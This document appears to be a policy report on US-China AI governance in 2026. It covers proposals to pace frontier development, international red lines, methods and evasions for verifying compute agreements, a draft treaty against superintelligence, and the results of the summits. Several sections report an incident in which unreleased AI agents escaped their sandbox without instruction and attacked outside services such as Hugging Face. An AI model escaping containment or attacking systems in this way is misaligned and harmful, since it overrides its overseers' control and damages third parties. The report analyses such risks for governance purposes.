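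IFP reviewed the evidence for this. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, and the research organisation METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Whether automation is already making AI improve faster is less clear. Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend for its Mythos models than for earlier ones, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

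Amodei believes the acceleration began that summer. In September he called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because of an incident in July. A swarm of unreleased OpenAI agents had broken out of their closed environment without being told to and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within a year a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet.

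On 30 November, Amodei made a more specific proposal that a company that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. The company could use the model for safety work immediately, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei separates using AI as an aid from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

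The wait would probably slow progress much less than it sounds. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, compared with the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly worse. That reason is hard to dispute, though the exact figures depend on one speculative forecasting model.

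A wait might still be useful as a time for inspection. Outside testers would get two or three months with each model before it helped design the next. Their access would then matter more than the length of the delay, and Amodei treats embedded evaluators, outsiders with the access of an employee, as the key to verifying any promise about pace. Mowshowitz says the laboratories have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The White House accord that companies signed in September also promises outside evaluators, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Companies that restrict American evaluators are unlikely to give Chinese evaluators more access.

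The proposal also has gaps. Amodei's rule covers "much more capable" models, so a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. A ban on self-improvement without human involvement has the same weakness as a requirement for "meaningful human control" over weapons, since a company could comply by having one engineer approve whatever the AI suggested. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would close both gaps, but it would also forbid much everyday programming.

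IFP would rather define the risky activities and have a government agency set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have reasons to move staff and chips into safety research or applications of existing models, so AI could still improve faster than it does now. Other proposals are blunter. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September asked the laboratories to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

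### Red lines

The best-known limit is the one Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024, that humans rather than AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system, but neither has much reason to cheat, since letting AI start a nuclear war would endanger its own country too. Few other bans would give both sides so little reason to cheat. A ban on mass surveillance by AI, for example, would forbid things that the Chinese government regards as ordinary policing, and American intelligence agencies also collect data on a vast scale.

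In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to carry out, on its own, seriously damaging cyberattacks, or to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

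Most of these lines are limits on ability, which is hard to test. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside services on their own. They did little damage, so the company could say that they never crossed the line on cyberattacks. A critic could answer that the line concerns what a system is able to do, and that the same agents might have done much worse. The scientists did not name anyone to decide such a case.

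*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from before mid-2024, and companies wrote many of them, so the overlap is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of what either government would sign.

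More than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call urged governments to reach an international agreement, with means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. It gave examples of what the lines might cover, such as AI in nuclear command, mass surveillance and systems that replicate themselves, but left the choice to governments. Governments now look almost certain to miss the deadline.

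### How an inspector might check

Two surveys, the first by Scher and Thiergart, describe how one state could check another's promises about AI. The second, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 18 experts and splits the task into checking whether a company's declared work is as described and whether the company is doing anything it hasn't declared. Suppose the United States and China promised to notify each other of every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and American inspectors wanted to check a Chinese data centre with 100,000 chips. They would need to find out whether the declared runs were as described and whether the data centre had carried out any others above the threshold.

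Inspectors would first have to find the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a cheat could spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors could visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs permission but no new technology. The time a chip takes to answer signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, but someone who extracted the chip's secret identifying key could fake the reply.

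The inspectors would then work out how many operations the chips could have performed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. If the company can account for 90% of that capacity, the rest comes to less than 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is too little for a secret run of 10²⁶. At the same rate, the unaccounted capacity would reach 10²⁶ after about four months, so the inspectors would have to keep a running total.

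Lower thresholds are safer against clever training methods but much harder to verify with this kind of bookkeeping. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ operations in the same data centre, the company would have to account for more than 99.8% of its capacity, and no power meter or usage log is likely to be that accurate.

A company could also falsify its log. To detect this, inspectors could pick entries at random, rerun the recorded work and compare the results. If 1% of the entries were false and rerunning a false entry always exposed it, checking 300 entries would catch at least one about 95% of the time. But rerunning the work requires the company's code and data, and often the model itself. The two governments would therefore need a small computing centre that both trusted not to leak, and Baker and colleagues list building one among the unsolved problems.

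Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic and check it against the declared work, but they would reveal even more if somebody tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the cables. Training a large model on many chips requires constantly passing huge amounts of data between them, while answering a user's question requires little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. The chips could then serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, and the inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. This looks like the most attractive technical check for rivals who distrust each other.

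If the rule concerned a model's abilities, the inspectors would also have to test the model without being able to steal it. Some Nvidia chips already have a sealed mode in which only code that both sides had approved would run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions could withstand a determined government.

None of this would reveal a data centre that nobody had declared. To find one, inspectors would depend on engineers who agreed to interviews, whistleblowers, and their own country's spies. A large secret project is hard to staff without somebody talking, but a Chinese engineer who reported one to foreigners would be taking a terrible risk, and a government could choose its most loyal engineers for the work.

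| Check | State of readiness | What a rival might learn | How a cheat might beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, visits and cameras | Possible now, with permission | Where the data centres are and how big | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Location signals from chips | Needs more secure chips | Roughly where each chip is | Copying the chip's secret key |
| Power meters and other sensors | Needs research | The kind of work under way, perhaps | Disguising one kind of work as another |
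| Devices on the cables between chips | Needs research and new devices | Potentially code, data and models | Tampering with the device |
| Repeating samples of work | Needs a computing centre both sides trust | Code, data and models, if the centre leaks | Work designed to pass the check |
| Slow outside connections | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Little beyond the layout of the site | Better methods of training over slow links |
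| Security features inside chips | Basic versions exist | Little, if the chip is secure | Hidden flaws planted by the chip's maker |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now | Research plans and who works on them | A small, loyal team |
| Spying | Already happens | Whatever the spies find | Secrecy, and allies who can't check the claim |

The least technical checks are the closest to ready, but they reveal an uncomfortable amount of information. For example, a register of data centres would also serve as a list of targets, which matters if either government has threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects.

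IFP reported in August that none of the technical methods for verifying AI agreements was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. It wants the American government and industry to build test facilities and hold a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected. This is sensible, because any real system would face opponents with far larger budgets. Until the technology exists, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking. It warns that without better verification, agreements to pace AI could turn into agreements to pause it, because it is much easier to verify that a data centre is closed than that an open one is doing only permitted work.

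### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. They define artificial superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's compute thresholds are far lower than those of the EU or the US.

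| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Forbidden |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one cluster | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

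Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone who stayed below the chip limit would need a long time to break the training limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so training it would have been illegal. Between 50 and 100 existing models also exceed the training limit, but people could keep using them.

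Under the draft, governments would not have to prove a developer's intention, because they would treat any unapproved work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council on which each had a veto. In an emergency, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries that joined would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project.

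Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the United States would give up its lead, companies would lose money, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign, so they suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They argue for the agreement because of the risk of human extinction, which many experts put at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable.

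The most awkward part of the draft is its ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The draft includes this ban because limits on training wouldn't last if scientists kept finding cheaper ways to train. An obvious objection is that it would outlaw much of what ordinary AI researchers do, including work on making models cheaper and more accurate for harmless purposes.

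Scher and colleagues reply that they also dislike the ban but see no way to avoid it. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and training it would then need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need special chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. They would exempt areas such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

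The answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who share its estimate of the danger. The ban would also cover more than the answer suggests. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train will often do the same for a general one, so officials would have to judge discoveries by where they might lead. Above 10²² operations, a university laboratory could use only methods already on an approved list, so it could not test a new one at a scale that 16 chips can reach in a week. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing scientists about their work, which would frighten more people than necessary after the China Initiative.

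### Are chips easier to control than uranium?

Nearly all these plans depend on chips. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries whose AI regulation met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. Members would accept inspection in return for chips, as countries without nuclear weapons do in return for reactors.

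His best argument is that AI chips have few suppliers. Each kind of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. The chips are expensive, a frontier training run needs thousands of them, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a city. A regulator would have to watch only five or ten companies. Germ weapons and hacking tools don't depend on comparable equipment that a regulator could count.

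Counting chips or limiting their connections also eases the worry about exposed secrets, one of the two reasons Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about military AI. A limit on scale doesn't address the other reason, the difficulty of telling civilian models from military ones.

Chips are harder to monitor than uranium for two lasting reasons. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. Uranium also leaves traces that inspectors can find long after the work has stopped, whereas a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions. The resulting model fits on a few disks. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less effective if training became much cheaper or developers learned to spread it over many sites. Scher and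 colleagues already see early signs that ability depends less on a single enormous training run than it did.

Chips are easy to track because a few companies dominate the supply chain, but those companies are in the United States and countries friendly to it, so Beijing could see an agreement on chips as the export controls under another name. As China replaces American chips with its own, inspectors will have more factories to watch, so a register of the world's chips would be easier to start now than in five years. The register would also require the United States to admit Chinese inspectors to sites in places such as Texas.

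## How far did the United States and China follow these principles in 2026?

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for incidents, but announced no inspections. Over the same period each government made its own AI rules, which have so far affected companies more than the presidents' agreements have.

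### What the presidents agreed

The two governments gave different accounts of the May meeting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covered aircraft, beef and rare earths but did not mention AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government didn't dispute this. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. Officials from the two countries had last met to discuss AI in Geneva two years earlier.

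The September results were more specific. Each government published its own list, and their wording on AI differs. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

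| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both countries will use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

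Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", politely declining to adopt the name. For now the two names cover much the same systems, because American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use the term for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say that no such system had been involved.

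The larger gap is that neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later the agreement seemed weaker. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other.

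In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and got into Hugging Face, and Xiao Qian notes that a Chinese open-source model from Z.AI helped to contain them. It is unclear whether the September texts would require Washington to report such an event, though the agents did little damage, which suggests not. But if similar agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether the American government had sent them, and a prompt call could have prevented retaliation for an accident. The channel is therefore the part of the September agreement closest to Xu's third principle, though it can't serve that principle until officials agree on what to report.

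In Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents went further in their statements but published less. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Taken literally, the first version would cover a ship's automatic anti-missile gun, which has to fire too quickly for anyone to approve each shot, but the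 second probably wouldn't. Neither version specifies what the human has to do.

The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of military decisions. That day the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear war, oil supplies and the United Nations, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that it brought no new agreement on advanced technology. The military understanding therefore rests on one official's account in a television interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work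 or how it would be monitored.

The nuclear statement of 2024 was much narrower but took longer to negotiate. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says Biden's officials needed more than a year, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and Beijing was reluctant to be seen to differ from Moscow. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen and also had farm trade and Iran to discuss, so their officials probably still have nearly all the detail to work out. Meanwhile both countries' armed forces are moving ahead with AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command doesn't contradict the understanding, but it will produce many cases in which somebody has to decide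 what counts as "major".

Trump was much less willing to accept rules that bind everyone. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. These positions are compatible if he wants an arrangement only between the two countries. Beijing wants a wider one. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), and a spokesman has asked for the United Nations to have a central role. A rule between two governments would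 be quicker to write, but it would leave out the countries whose data centres the American chip rules already govern.

### Recognition in the summit texts

In May the White House described a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments added "respect", which was the closest they came to Xu's second principle. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang Yi told reporters that respect means accepting each country's choice of social system and development path, and that fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". American and Soviet officials interpreted a very similar phrase very differently after 1972.

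The White House agreed to the words but hasn't endorsed these definitions. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, had already called the May wording a "mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said of AI, "We must stay ahead", and Trump said, "whoever wins SI wins". An American official who believes that can't also promise not to seek an advantage. Xi has also made clear that he wants China to lead the world in AI, and neither government has yet accepted the possibility of being overtaken.

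### Rules that each government made alone

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department published an interim final rule, which can take effect before officials respond to public comments. It requires licences for specified exports of advanced computing equipment to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also limits large-scale use of data centres abroad by companies based in China and other countries on a US restricted list. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy.

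The rule does well on clarity, because anyone can read it in the Federal Register and look up where a company has its headquarters. It does badly on the other two principles, because a Chinese retailer renting thousands of chips for a shopping assistant faces the same limit as a laboratory working for the army. Washington still licenses the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, for sale to China, though Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of them. If the rule's purpose were purely military, it might depend on how the renter uses the chips, but officials also want to keep the American lead. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

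The order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian systems is easier to defend. A government can choose its own suppliers, and the order left American companies free to keep using Chinese models. But it excludes products because of who made them, and if it covers open-weight models that an agency runs on its own computers, it also stops uses that send no data to China. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Alibaba's ban on Claude, which was, at least formally, the company's own decision. Alibaba also gave up every use of the model because of one alleged flaw, including uses the flaw might not have affected.

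The year's least transparent measure applied to an American company. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government early access to the most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration has not published the framework, so American laboratories have to follow rules that they may not be able to read. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic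 Party, the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters.

On 16 October China proposed its main new measure, draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The controls would apply to installing a restricted model abroad, but not to giving foreigners access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

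These exceptions protect routine practice better than any American measure of the year, because they cover researchers who publish papers and customers who pay for access. The rules are not fully clear, though. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, so they have duties before they know the final rules. A developer that has published a model's parameters but not the method that produced them would presumably still need a licence to share the method. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's demand that other governments remove technology barriers, since China is now keeping valuable technology at home for security reasons, as Washington does with chips.

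China has suspended some of its controls on rare earths until 10 January 2027 but has kept those on seven heavy rare earths. China had 91% of the world's rare earth refining capacity in 2024, so American manufacturers depend on Chinese licensing officials much as Chinese laboratories depend on American ones.

| Measure | Published and definite? | Accepts the rival's development? | Exempts routine practice? |
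|---|---|---|---|
| Joint incident channel | Published, but "incident" has no definition | Yes | Not yet, since nobody has said what to report |
| US limits on overseas data centres | Yes | No | Only small-scale use |
| US removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Clear about whose products | Mostly, since DeepSeek can still sell elsewhere | Not by type of use |
| US framework for frontier models, and the June withdrawal | No | Yes, for Chinese open-weight models | No, customers lost both models for weeks |
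| China's draft controls on AI exports | Published, but not final | Mostly, though it withholds some technology | Yes, for public work and online access |

China comes out slightly ahead in this comparison, mostly because its draft list contains careful exceptions. That lead deserves little weight, because a ministry can apply a well-written list harshly and nobody has yet seen how Chinese officials will use this one. The United States has also had many more chances to make mistakes, since American companies make the best chips and models and its government therefore has more to control.

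### Next steps, and what stands in their way

Xiao Qian, who helped write the Chinese glossary, set out an agenda three weeks before the September summit. Her most modest proposal is for agencies in each country to name officials whom the other side can reach in an emergency, then build up to a fuller crisis system. The September channel is supposed to do more than this, but naming these contacts would be a quick way to start it.

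One obstacle is what she calls an "expertise-authority gap". The engineers who understand a runaway model work for companies, while the officials authorised to speak to a foreign government work in ministries and might learn of the accident late. The other government also has to take the call. In February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they are still working out how to communicate in crises involving ordinary weapons too.

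Xiao also suggests that the two governments draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber acts using AI that neither would accept, and agree on categories of infrastructure to protect. This would be a conduct rule, like the rule against pointing guns at a passing ship, but violations would be harder for the other side to see. American agencies said in 2024 that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had hidden inside American energy and water networks. Beijing denied it. Chinese officials could promise not to attack water systems without changing anything they admit to doing. So could American officials, whose own hackers may well have similar access in China. A list could still help against criminals and terrorists, whom both governments want to stop.

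Her third idea is a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare how each country tests models before release, classifies risks and reports accidents. It resembles the annual meetings of American and Soviet naval officers. Its success would depend on who attended. In Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts led by officials from the White House and State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese team, and that the agencies that normally handle AI policy only assisted. Beijing seems to have wanted the talks to steady relations with Washington, whereas the Americans wanted to discuss national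 security. Xiao also says scientists must be able to disagree openly without risking their next visa, and suggests meeting online or in third countries.

Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political, and asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. Neither followed this advice very well. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation two weeks before Xi reached Washington, and the data centre rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China published its draft export controls a month before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not saying publicly what it wants from the talks, which has let Washington shape most of the agenda.

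The Center for American Progress is more worried about people losing control of advanced AI. In September it proposed five results for the talks:

- a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, which would justify slowing development
- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
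- a statement from both presidents about the danger

The governments have agreed to create something like the red phone, but the other four haven't appeared in either side's published lists.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from China. Around the start of September, a post from the state broadcaster, CCTV, set conditions for talks with the United States. It first asked for a distinction between a genuine threat and "merely technological competition". This is almost the same as Xu's third principle from four months earlier, but observers took this source to be signalling for the government. The Center for American Progress wants the United States to accept the offer and start with a narrow definition. It admits that Chinese experts define loss of control in many ways, and that a government that doesn't want to agree can always find fault with a definition.

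The two sides might make more progress by discussing a specific case. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Americans could influence China by honestly describing what they have seen and done, and the think tank suggests starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack. Chinese officials could then say whether they consider the attack a genuine threat. One drawback for Washington is that the briefing would reveal how unreleased American agents behave, but OpenAI has already disclosed the incident.

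CCTV's other condition was that any rules be public, bind American companies too, and include outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away and the federal framework is still secret. Publishing the framework would be the simplest way for Washington to answer the complaint, and would let American negotiators ask for the same openness about how Chinese regulators check models.

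Slowing development is the hardest item. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress hopes that Chinese cooperation could change his mind, but if Beijing reasons the same way about Washington, neither will go first. The IFP report recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for a period of very rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking them. This would be an easier first step, because neither country would have to slow down while its officials did the work.

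The think tank proposes publishing research on how to control AI. It argues that better control methods give no country a lasting advantage, and that the United States would gain even if China didn't reciprocate, because Chinese models would become safer. But a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon. Companies would therefore have reason to withhold some of the research, and officials would have to decide which findings to share.

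AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reports that by July American officials had cut back the summit's formal agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. AI will have to share time with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January.
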